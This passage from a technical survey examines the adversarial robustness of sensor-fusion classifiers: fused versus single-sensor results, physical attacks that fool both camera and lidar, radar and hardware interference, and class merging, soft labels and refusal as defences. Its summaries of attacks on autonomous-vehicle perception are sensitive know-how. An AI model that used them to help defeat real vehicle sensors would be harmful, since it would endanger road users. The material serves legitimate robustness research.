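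| Network and attack | Score without attack | Score under attack | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only, sound attacked | 38.3 | 18.3 | 52% |
| Fused, sound attacked | 42.7 | 31.0 | 27% |
| Fused, picture attacked | 42.7 | 33.9 | 21% |
| Fused, both attacked | 42.7 | 18.2 | 57% |

The fused network ends with a higher score and loses a smaller share of its original score when the attacker can reach only the sound. If the attacker can reach both inputs, the two networks end with about the same score, and the fused one has lost more because it started higher. Li and colleagues conclude that fused networks are not necessarily more robust, while Wang and colleagues conclude that they usually are. Both conclusions fit this table, because Wang and colleagues compared networks under attacks on a single sensor.

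The choice of baseline matters as much. To show the benefit of fusion, Wang and colleagues compare a fused detector under a lidar attack with a lidar-only detector under the same attack. An engineer deciding whether to add lidar to a camera would also want to compare the fused detector with the camera alone, which a lidar attack cannot affect. On KITTI, the colour image alone scores 92.9. Adding the other two inputs through standard fusion raises the score by 0.6 points but lets an attacker with access to the lidar data reduce it to 1.6. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, likewise warns that fusion adds points of attack where the system aligns and combines its data.

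Tests can also overestimate robustness when the combined inputs are not independent. *CAM-VFD* (2026) describes a detector of forged videos that combines three analyses of the same clip. A 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 79.4% when applied to one analysis, and to 77.7% when applied to all three. These drops are much smaller than those on KITTI or Kinetics-Sounds. But a forger who edits the video would normally affect all three analyses, so the test with one attacked analysis provides little evidence about independent sensors.

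Results on early and late fusion conflict too. Wang and colleagues found early fusion more robust before adversarial training, while Yang and colleagues found it less robust on action videos and on clips of film reviews. The action test used several frames of one video as inputs, and the attacker could alter one of them, so the test had little in common with combining a camera and a lidar. Neither result supports a general rule about where to combine sensors.

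### How far the networks are from the ideal

Nobody can calculate the minimum error under attack for these tasks, but a network that doesn't use the attacked input gives a useful reference point. With lidar attacked on KITTI, standard fusion scores 1.6 for cars, odd-one-out fusion scores 87.8, and the detector without lidar scores 93.2. If the attack on odd-one-out fusion was close to the worst possible, better fusion can recover at least 86 of the 92 points that standard fusion loses. Odd-one-out fusion has to identify which input was attacked, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

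*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* calls the accuracy of a network that leaves out the attacked input an upper bound, but a defense can exceed it because an altered input can still carry information. For the same reason, the ideal classifier for two normal sensors gave the exposed sensor half weight instead of none. Against the weaker, transferred attacks on EPIC-Kitchens, odd-one-out fusion identified 24.5% to 27.1% of actions correctly, slightly more in each case than the network that left out the attacked input.

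With two sensors, it is harder to judge how far a classifier falls short of the ideal. An ideal classifier can withstand small changes to one sensor's reading but not the replacement of the whole reading, and fragile feature networks can make a small change have the same effect as a replacement. Measuring this effect for colour and thermal cameras would require testing a thermal-only network, a colour-only network and a fused network with robust features on the same scenes with the same attack budget.

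## Physical attacks that reach several sensors at once

The fusion experiments above mostly altered one sensor's data after capture. A physical attacker changes the scene instead, and every sensor pointed at it may record the change. Even when a camera and a lidar have unrelated noise, a dented traffic cone changes both sensors' readings.

### Independent noise and independent exposure

Conditional independence describes sensors that nobody is attacking, so a designer can't use it to determine what an attacker can reach. We call two sensors independently exposed to an attack if the change that alters one sensor's reading does not alter the other's.

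Sensors can be vulnerable to the same attack whether or not their noise is correlated. Changing an object's shape can affect both a camera and a lidar, even if their noise is independent. Two different models of motion sensor on the same frame have correlated noise because they pick up the same vibrations, but a sound that makes one resonate will usually not affect the other. Exposure also depends on the attack. A sticker changes the camera image but barely affects the lidar.

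The earlier calculations for joint attacks let the attacker change each sensor's reading separately, but the changes a physical object causes are linked. In the one-number example with two independent sensors, if an object can shift both readings in the same direction by up to 1, the minimum attacked error is 7.9%, the same as when the attacker can change them separately. But if every change that raises one reading lowers the other by the same amount, the changes cancel when the classifier adds the readings, and the error stays at 0.23%. A realistic test therefore has to alter all the sensors' data in a way that one real object could.

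### A traffic cone that both sensors missed

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption that at least one sensor always escapes the attack. They slightly reshaped a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car, and tried them on the object detectors in Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems. These systems run separate networks for camera and lidar and combine the outputs using fixed rules. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, in which case no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered it.

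| Test | Sensors | Ordinary object detected | Reshaped object missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects rendered into 100 recorded scenes | Camera and lidar | 100% | 91–100% |
| Full-size printed cube on a road | Lidar only | 84 of 99 frames | 107 of 108 frames |
| Printed cone in the laboratory, at 1:6.67 scale | Camera and lidar | 19 of 20 positions | 18 of 20 positions |
| Simulated drives at 30 km/h | Camera and lidar | 100 of 100 runs | 100 of 100 runs |

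In the simulated drives, Apollo stopped for every ordinary cone and hit every reshaped one. The detection rate in the first row is 100% because the researchers used only scenes in which the systems detected the ordinary object.

The attack succeeded in every rendered scene when each point on the cone's surface could move by up to 2 cm along each axis, in 93% of scenes with a limit of 1 cm, and in 76% with a limit of half a centimetre. Random dents of about the same average size as the 2 cm changes hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so ordinary wear would seldom hide one. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly which networks the vehicle uses. A toy car designed against one pair of networks fooled the other pairs about 75% of the time.

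The physical evidence is more limited than the rendered evidence. Cao and colleagues lost access to their test vehicle after the lidar trial, so they never tested both sensors together at full scale. Eighteen successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The laboratory positions also correspond to a cone only 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors, while the researchers estimate that a car travelling at 25 mph needs 7 metres to brake. The evidence for distances at which a car could still stop comes from rendering, where the cone went undetected in over 95% of tests between 5 and 35 metres.

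These results show that these systems can be attacked jointly, but they don't establish the lowest error that any classifier could reach. A metre-high cone whose surface has moved by a few centimetres still looks nothing like an empty road in a photograph or a lidar scan, so the trained networks are a more likely cause than overlap between the classes. The effects of two simple defences support this. Smoothing the inputs reduced the attack's success on the cone from 100% to 66% without reducing detection of ordinary cones. Retraining one of the camera networks on attacked examples reduced the attack's success on the bench from 100% to 69%. Both defences still failed most of the time, and an attacker who knew about the smoothing might get around it.

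### Which input is weaker

An attack on two sensors may succeed mostly because of its effect on one of them. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, tested this on a detector that combines camera and lidar features before predicting bounding boxes. They designed a coloured object to sit on a car's roof and rendered it into both sensors' data, accounting for sunlight and anything that would block the view. The same object had to work on every car in a dataset. They used two datasets, KITTI and the larger XENITH, which was recorded by self-driving cars in North American cities.

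The table gives the share of attacks that hid the car or made the detector report a vehicle that wasn't there. In every row, the object appears in both sensors' data, but the researchers optimised it against only the inputs named in that row.

| Detector | Input targeted | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | None (random object) | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Camera and lidar | Lidar | 10.1% | 15.3% |
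| Camera and lidar | Camera | 28.4% | 49.6% |
| Camera and lidar | Both | 34.7% | 49.8% |
| Lidar only | Lidar | 33.2% | 32.6% |

The camera was clearly the weaker input. Targeting the lidar as well added six points on KITTI and almost nothing on XENITH. Compared with using lidar alone, adding a camera protected the system well against an object designed to fool only the lidar, but against one designed to fool both, it gave no protection on KITTI and made the system considerably worse on XENITH.

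Cao and colleagues, by contrast, fooled lidar networks almost every time. This is probably because their object had to hide only itself, so the attacker controlled the whole surface that the lidar measured, whereas the roof object used by Tu and colleagues had to hide a car whose unchanged surface kept returning normal lidar points. Tu and colleagues also let their object take any colours, which gave the attacker wide freedom against the camera. Their ranking of the two inputs may therefore not hold for other kinds of attack.

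The trained detector's weaknesses caused most of the missed cars. On XENITH, adversarial training combined with removing noise from the image features cut the share of missed cars from 43.2% to 3.6%, while average precision on ordinary data fell by less than one point. The same training reduced false detections much less, from 11.8% to 7.5%.

Tu and colleagues attribute many of the remaining false detections to the way the detector matches pixels to lidar points, a weakness that neither sensor has on its own. A pixel gives a direction but no distance, so the detector can attach image features from the roof object to lidar points far behind it. The match is also slightly off because the camera captures its image in an instant, while the lidar takes time to complete a sweep.

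All of these results come from rendered data that left out shadows and reflective materials. The objects also worked less well on a dataset other than the one they were designed on. One designed on KITTI succeeded on 16.9% of XENITH cars, and one designed on XENITH succeeded on 18.2% of KITTI cars.

### Adding radar

Cao and colleagues suggested that radar might make their attack harder, but warned that a change of shape could affect radar too. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, tested systems that add radar to lidar and cameras. On a real vehicle testbed, two small objects placed in the scene kept a car continuously hidden from a system that used all three sensors. In separate tests on Apollo, the attack could cause collisions.

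Unlike the reshaped cone, the radar part of this attack removes information. A radar reports an object only if its echo rises above a threshold set from the background noise. The attackers' objects deflected enough of the signal to bring the car's echo below that threshold. A designer could lower the threshold, but trees, buildings and lamp posts would then set off more false alarms. The attack makes radar readings from "car" and "no car" overlap more, and training on the same radar readings cannot undo that. A better classifier might still find the car in the camera and lidar data, which the objects disturb without covering the whole vehicle.

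Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole fusion system and can choose the road, the weather and the car to hide. Such an attacker needs only one success in a chosen scene, and one success also disproves the claim that three kinds of sensor cannot fail together. But a success rate measured in chosen scenes does not estimate how often a vehicle on an ordinary journey would be at risk. That also depends on how many people would attempt an attack.

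The newest tests leave the question of radar largely open. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* excluded simultaneous attacks. An April 2026 review by Khan, Islam and Hasan, *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, covers 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception published from 2019 to 2025. Only a few of the studies cover attacks on fusion, and the review lists limited real-world testing among the main gaps.

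Khan and his co-authors also simulated their own attack, using an infrared laser against the camera and false signals against the lidar to create an object that isn't there. The two signals must agree with each other. Cao's and Zhu's teams both chose a single kind of object because coordinating separate attacks is difficult and expensive. Having to attack each sensor with a different signal thus makes a joint attack harder, but does not rule it out.

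### Interference with the sensor hardware

An attacker can also interfere with the sensors themselves. *SoK*, the 2025 review of sensor hardware mentioned earlier, covers "out-of-band" signals, which a sensor is not meant to measure but responds to anyway. For example, a microphone can register ultrasound or a flickering laser as speech. The review excludes deceptive objects and false lidar pulses, so it complements the experiments above.

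| Interference | Sensors that respond | Can spare sensors help? |
|---|---|---|
| Sound or ultrasound | Microphones; motion sensors, near their resonant frequencies | Yes |
| Laser light | Light sensors; microphones; pressure sensors | Yes |
| Radio waves | Sensors whose wiring picks up the frequency used | Yes |
| Signals sent through power or ground cables | Potentially every sensor connected to them | No |

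Two sensors in the same row aren't necessarily vulnerable to the same signal. Many microphones respond to a wide range of ultrasound, but a motion sensor responds strongly only near its own resonant frequency, which differs between models. One defense suggested in the review is to build several sensing elements with different resonant frequencies into one accelerometer, so that at least one keeps working during an attack. A laser beam is narrow and has to hit each sensor it disturbs. Most radio attacks work only at short range, and ordinary radio interference rarely affects miniature motion sensors.

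Cables are the clearest route for one physical attack to reach several sensors, even sensors that measure entirely different things. A designer who wants each sensor's exposure to attack to be independent therefore has to check the wiring as well as the kinds of sensor.

Some shared routes are harder to spot because they pass through a part that the user may not think of as a sensor. Many cameras, for example, use motion sensors to steady the image. Earlier experiments showed that sound can disturb this stabilisation and blur the picture, and the camera-radar study modelled its motion blur on them. A loud enough tone at the right frequency could therefore affect a camera, even though a camera doesn't measure sound.

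Sometimes the attacker needs to reach only one sensor, because the fusion algorithm gives that sensor most of the weight. The review describes a vehicle that estimates its position from satellite signals, lidar and motion sensors. When the lidar and motion readings are both uncertain, the algorithm relies mainly on the satellite signal, so an attacker who fakes that signal can control the estimated position.

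## Redefining the classes

Even when one attack can reach every sensor, a designer can change the list of classes. A car that brakes the same way for pedestrians and cyclists may not need separate labels for them, and if they share a label, confusing the two no longer counts as an error.

### Merging cannot raise the limit

Take any classifier h for the original classes and merge its outputs, so that wherever it used to answer "pedestrian" or "cyclist" it now answers "vulnerable road user". Suppose h withstood the attack on some object, meaning that it gave the correct class for every reading the attacker could produce. The merged classifier gives the correct group for all of those readings, so it withstands the attack too. Every former success remains a success, and merging cannot increase the attacked error of h. This also holds for the best h, so

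minimum attacked error (merged classes) ≤ minimum attacked error (original classes).

The proof works for any distributions, any norm and any number of sensors, as long as the attacker's options stay the same. It also shows that splitting a class can never lower the limit.

The result applies to errors counted per object, but a score that averages over classes can get worse when classes are merged. If a classifier never fails on classes A and B but fails on 30% of class C, merging A and B raises its average error over the classes from 10% to 15%.

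Suppose a sensor returns one number, and three equally common classes, A, B and C, have means of 0, 2 and 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker's budget is 0.5, and the classifier's thresholds are 1 and 6. Under attack, the classifier gets an A-object wrong whenever noise raises the reading by more than 0.5, which happens 30.9% of the time. It mistakes B-objects for A equally often. Errors between B and C require noise of more than 3.5 standard deviations, which happens 0.02% of the time. The average error rate over the three classes is 20.6%. No classifier can do noticeably better, because the Gaussian theorem implies an error rate of at least 30.9% across A and B, which make up two thirds of the objects.

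| Classes | Minimum error, no attack | Minimum error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | 10.6% | 20.6% |
| A and B merged | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| Either other pair merged | 10.6% | 20.6% |

Merging the right pair removes almost all of the error, and merging a wrong one removes almost none.

### What the system loses

Merging classes lowers the error partly because it makes the task easier. Merging all three would reduce the error to zero, but the sensor would then be useless. If the system later needs to know whether an object is an A or a B, it has to use the same readings, and an attacker can again cause errors on 30.9% of those objects. Identifying first the group and then the member does not avoid this limit unless one step uses new information.

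Whether merging A and B is worthwhile depends on how the system uses the label. Let c be the loss from confusing A with B, and d the loss from treating an object in a way that is safe for both. Under attack, keeping the classes separate leads to an average loss of 0.31c per object, so merging is better when d is below 0.31c. With no attack, the cut-off is 0.16c. For a car that brakes for both pedestrians and cyclists, d is close to zero. It is much higher for signs setting speed limits of 30 and 80, since driving at 30 past both would obstruct traffic.

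### Which classes attacks confuse

Merging can help a real system only if attacks mostly cause confusion within groups that the designer is willing to merge. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, found this pattern in six image datasets. Their adversarially trained networks mostly confused similar classes under attack, such as the digits 6 and 8 on house numbers, or cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. They give full figures for the 1,000 cats in the CIFAR-10 test set:

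| Answer for cat images | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 710 | 262 |
| Another animal | 248 | 641 |
| A vehicle | 42 | 97 |

With the six animal classes merged, the network would have classified 90.3% of the attacked cats correctly instead of 26.2%. That figure is probably too favourable, because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attack, so it did not need to produce "truck" if "dog" was easier to reach.

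Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, report the same grouping in another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Attacks almost never made the network classify a vehicle as an animal. Low rates for individual pairs of classes can still add up. In the results of Tian and colleagues, the network classified at most 3.4% of the attacked cats as any single vehicle class, but 9.7% as one of the four vehicle classes.

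A better test is to train a network on the merged classes and attack it directly. Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) did this as one step of a larger experiment in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*. Their network classified CIFAR-10 photographs only as living or non-living. Its accuracy was 96.6% without an attack and 84.3% under attack, compared with 83.7% and 38.8% for a network with all ten classes. Part of the improvement comes from the easier task, since labelling every image "living" would score 60%.

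The groups may reflect the backgrounds in the training images rather than overlap between the objects themselves. Tian and colleagues gave handwritten digits coloured backgrounds, with some digits sharing a colour, and retrained the network. Under attack, it confused the digits that shared a background. In CIFAR-10, replacing the backgrounds of the cat images with plain white raised accuracy on attacked cat images from 26.2% to 40.3%. A designer who merges classes because a network confuses them may therefore lose a useful distinction because of a flaw in the training images.

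Removing a competing class also does not protect every image. When the researchers left dogs out of the training data, the attack still worked on 81 of the 200 cat images it had previously caused to be classified as dogs.

For wearable sensors, Kurniawan and colleagues' criticality measure could help find classes to merge. By this measure, walking and stair climbing were hard to separate without the ankle device. A step counter could treat them as one activity, but a system that estimates energy use probably could not.

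### Grouping road signs by shape

Chandrasekaran and colleagues use groups but keep the original classes. In their hierarchical classifier, a root network picks a group and a leaf network picks a class within it. An attacker who cannot fool the root can only make the classifier confuse classes within that group.

A smaller group can also make the leaf's guarantee stronger. The leaf is a voting classifier like the ones certified on CIFAR-10 earlier. If its added noise has standard deviation σ, the winning class has a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up a share p₂, no Euclidean change smaller than

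R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and a round speed-limit sign gets 70% of the votes, a triangular sign 25%, and two other round signs 4% and 1%. R is then 0.30. If the root has already established that the sign is round, the leaf can drop the triangular sign and rescale the remaining votes, which raises R to 0.78.

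The whole system's guarantee is only as strong as that of its weaker step, because an attacker who fools the root sends the image to the wrong leaf. On CIFAR-10, the hierarchy raised accuracy under attack from 38.8% to 45.5%, although a published network without a hierarchy had already reached 44.7%. On MNIST, with groups found by a clustering algorithm, accuracy under attack fell from 87.1% to 84.7%. Both steps used the same image, so the hierarchy could not have changed the lowest achievable error under attack. The gain on CIFAR-10 must have come from better training or from using three networks instead of one.

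The road-sign experiment adds new information, in the form of lidar data. The root uses this data to recognise the sign's shape, with 98.0% accuracy, and the leaf identifies the sign from the camera image. The table gives certified accuracy at three noise levels for the 43 kinds of sign in a German dataset, measured on 3,000 images per shape.

| Noise σ | Round signs: one classifier | Round signs: hierarchy | Triangular signs: one classifier | Triangular signs: hierarchy |
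|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77.7% | 79.3% | 71.6% | 76.5% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% | 58.4% | 50.7% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 31.7% | 35.5% | 20.4% | 32.8% |

These gains are for individual groups. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the two approaches' certified accuracy over all signs only as comparable. The average certified radius hardly changed, rising from 1.083 to 1.090 for round signs at the lowest noise level.

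The guarantee also assumes that the attacker changes only the camera image. Stickers on a sign left its lidar shape intact, which supports the assumption for that kind of attack. When the researchers attacked a lidar shape classifier directly, they made it output "circle" in 91% of attempts by moving points by at most an estimated 3 cm. They consider such changes noticeable and therefore outside their threat model. But reshaping the traffic cone moved its surface points by similar distances and fooled both sensors, so a designer can't safely exclude such changes. In this experiment, the benefit comes from the second sensor as well as from the groups, and it depends on the attacker being unable to affect that sensor's readings.

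In another test, grouping speakers by gender before identifying them roughly doubled the average certified radius for women's voices, from 0.123 to 0.255, with noise of 0.025. The larger radius is about ten times the noise level. Under the formula above, the winning class would have to receive all but about one in 10²⁴ votes, which no feasible number of sampled votes could establish. Unless the radius and the noise are in different units, the doubling is not reliable evidence.

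### When the classes themselves are ambiguous

Better sensors will not separate two classes if nobody can say where one ends and the other begins. Kamberov defines this kind of ambiguity in terms of perception. Two inputs are "indiscriminable" to a person at a given time if the person has no usable knowledge that they differ, and each is then a Doppelgänger of the other. As in the row of stimuli described earlier, a person may be unable to tell the first input from the second, or the second from the third, but still be able to tell the first from the third.

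Joining pairs of Doppelgängers into chains gives a test for whether a robust classifier exists. All inputs that a chain can connect form one "elementary set", and a classifier that never separates Doppelgängers must give the whole set one label. A robust classifier that uses m labels therefore exists only if there are at least m elementary sets. For example, four sets can be grouped into two classes in seven ways, but they cannot be grouped into five classes. Reducing the number of labels can make a robust classifier possible, but the merged classes must also follow the boundaries of the elementary sets, and those boundaries may not be useful.

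This test can be far too strict for a sensor. Suppose two readings are "indiscriminable" if they differ by less than some small amount. In the example with classes A, B and C, a chain of indiscriminable readings then connects 0 to 10, so all the readings belong to one elementary set and no classifier with two labels passes the test. Yet the minimum attacked error for the merged classes is only 0.02%, because almost no objects produce readings near the boundary.

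Kamberov also measures the ambiguity of a particular classifier. Its "region of conceptual ambiguity" contains every input that has a Doppelgänger with a different label. The probability of this region is an upper limit on how often an attack using Doppelgängers can succeed. Suppose that brightness is spread evenly from 1 to 100, people cannot see differences of less than 2%, and a classifier labels inputs of 50 or more "bright". The region runs from 49.0 to 51.0 and contains 2% of inputs, so these attacks can succeed at most 2% of the time, even though no robust classifier exists for this problem.

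A second measure, "conceptual entropy", describes the ambiguity at a single input x:

H(x) = −Σⱼ pⱼ(x) log pⱼ(x),

where pⱼ(x) is the share of x and its Doppelgängers that the classifier puts in class j. It is zero if they all have the same label. With logarithms to base 2, it is almost exactly 1 bit at a brightness of 50 and 0.8 bits at 50.5.

For problems that have a robust classifier, accuracy and robustness to Doppelgängers eventually become the same goal. Suppose a class contains half of all inputs, and every input together with its Doppelgängers makes up at least 1% of all inputs. If a classifier recognises more than 98% of the class, the members it misses make up less than 1% of all inputs. These mistakes are too few to include an input and all its Doppelgängers, so every misclassified member has a correctly labelled Doppelgänger. The classifier can then become more robust only by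 removing mistakes.

A clearer rule can also remove ambiguity without merging classes, and this makes extra sensors more useful. In the earlier example, 4% of objects were pickups that people labelled "car" or "truck" at random, and no number of sensors could bring the error below 2%. Suppose the designer decides that every pickup is a truck. With one sensor, the lowest error without an attack barely changes, from 4.2% to 4.1%, because pickup readings still lie between those of cars and other trucks. With four independent sensors, it falls from 2.0% to about 0.5%.

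### Why coarse labels can make training worse

*Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019) offers some support for choosing classes that lie far apart. It reports results for networks trained on three sets of 50 bird species. Fooling the network took a perturbation of 0.0095 on the paper's relative scale when the species were hard to separate, 0.0159 for a random selection, and 0.0216 when they were easy to separate. But each set contained different birds, so the comparison does not show what happens when a designer merges labels for the same birds.

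Training directly on merged labels can increase vulnerability. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) trained networks on fine labels and on the broader classes that contain them. The networks trained on fine labels were more accurate under attack on both artificial data and CIFAR-100. They suggest that a network that has to tell dog breeds apart learns features more specific to each breed.

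Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, prove that a similar effect occurs in a small network. Their data consist of k clusters, with about half in each class. The cluster centres lie at right angles to one another and have length √d, where d is the number of values in a reading. When the network learns only the two classes, gradient descent (the usual training method) makes each neuron respond to an average of the cluster centres.

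Such averages are accurate but easy to attack. An attacker can lower the evidence for every cluster of the correct class while raising it for every cluster of the other class. For an input at a cluster centre, a change of length √(d/k) is enough to cancel the evidence. A classifier that recognises each cluster separately can withstand changes of up to about √(d/2), half the distance between two centres. With d = 10,000 values and k = 100 clusters, the two distances are 10 and 71. Li and colleagues prove that the same kind of network can withstand changes of order √d if it first learns the individual clusters and the designer then merges its outputs into classes. They also report that finer labels improved robustness in experiments on artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

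This agrees with the merging theorem, which concerns the best possible classifier and does not predict the result of training on merged labels. The theorem does guarantee that merging the outputs of an already trained classifier cannot increase its error under attack. Where fine labels are available, it is therefore safer to train on them and merge the outputs afterward.

Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers, also conclude that finer labels may improve robustness. They describe related work by Mao and colleagues, who trained networks on several tasks at once, such as locating objects and estimating their distance. This improved robustness even when an attacker targeted only one task, but the benefit disappeared when the tasks were highly correlated. Most of the surveyed papers tested only images, so finer labels still need testing on radar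 and other sensors.

Fine labels help only if they are accurate. Sanyal and colleagues prove that a few random labelling mistakes can make a classifier extremely vulnerable to attack if it fits every training label. Suppose readings form 100 equally common tight clusters, each belonging entirely to one class, and 1% of the training labels are wrong. With about 76,000 training examples, there is at least a 95% chance that every cluster contains a mislabelled example. A classifier that has memorised all the labels then misclassifies some point close to every reading, so an attacker who can move readings across the width of a cluster can make it misclassify every object. If the clusters are well separated, the minimum attacked error is still zero, so here too the weakness comes from training.

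### Soft labels

A soft label records disagreement between labellers, which a single label hides. If half of the labellers call a pickup a car and half call it a truck, the training target becomes 50% for each class. A classifier that reports 50% for each is then correct, and the random labels no longer create an unavoidable error.

The attacker can still change the reported probability. In the one-number example with class means of ±2, a reading of 0 gives a 50% probability of class A, and moving the reading to 0.5 raises it to 88%. A soft answer gives the rest of the system a measure of how uncertain the original reading was, but an attacker can replace that uncertainty with false confidence. If the car eventually has to choose between two actions, it also needs a cut-off, and the attacker can push readings across it as before.

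Label smoothing resembles soft labelling but contains no information about ambiguity. It lowers the target for the labelled class from 100% to, say, 90% and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes, whether the picture shows a pickup or an obvious car. Networks trained this way can appear robust because smoothing disrupts the gradients that many attacks follow. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that attacks overcame this protection by using larger steps, repeated attempts and different starting points. The same checks would be sensible for any claim that human soft labels make a network robust.

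### Refusing to answer

Letting the classifier refuse unclear readings is like merging the classes for those readings alone. It still labels clear readings "A" or "B", and a refusal in effect means "A or B". The earlier result that refusal cannot lower the minimum attacked error assumed that every refusal is a failure. Refusal may be worthwhile if it does less harm than a mistake, because the car can slow down or a person can take over.

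Suppose the classifier in the one-number example refuses to answer for readings between −1 and 1, and the attacker's budget is 1. The classifier then labels an A-object "B" only if its original reading is below 0, so the rate of wrong answers under attack is 2.3%, compared with 15.9% without refusals. But the classifier also refuses on 15.7% of untouched objects, and the attacker can force a refusal whenever an A-object's reading is below 2, which is half the time.

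If a mistake has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of r, the total loss under attack is 0.023 + 0.477r. For this to be lower than the loss from always answering, r must be below about 0.28. The new rule would help an attacker who wants to stop the car.

Adding a label for unfamiliar inputs can also create new ambiguity. Kamberov considers a training set that covers only part of an elementary set, with the label "NA" for everything outside the training data. Some training examples then have Doppelgängers labelled "NA", although nobody can see any difference between them. This does little harm if the system treats "NA" as a reason for caution, but it is more serious if the system ignores objects with that label.

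### Small changes that alter the true class

Resisting every small change is not always correct. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that altered their class according to human labellers. Some networks kept their original answers because their designers had trained or certified them to ignore changes of that size. Such networks pass the usual robustness test even though they misclassify the changed images. The researchers found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made this error more common.

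Whether the old or the new answer is correct depends on what changed. If someone alters a camera's data so that a speed limit of 30 looks like 80, the sign still shows 30 and the original label is still correct. If the highway authority repaints the sign, the limit really is 80 and the classifier should change its answer. Both events can produce the same picture, so a classifier that relies only on the picture can't be right in both cases.

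A designer therefore has to either choose a perturbation budget smaller than the changes that turn one genuine class into another, or merge those classes. Merging "30" and "80" into "speed limit" makes it reasonable to require the same answer for both signs, but the car would then have to get the number from another source, such as a map.
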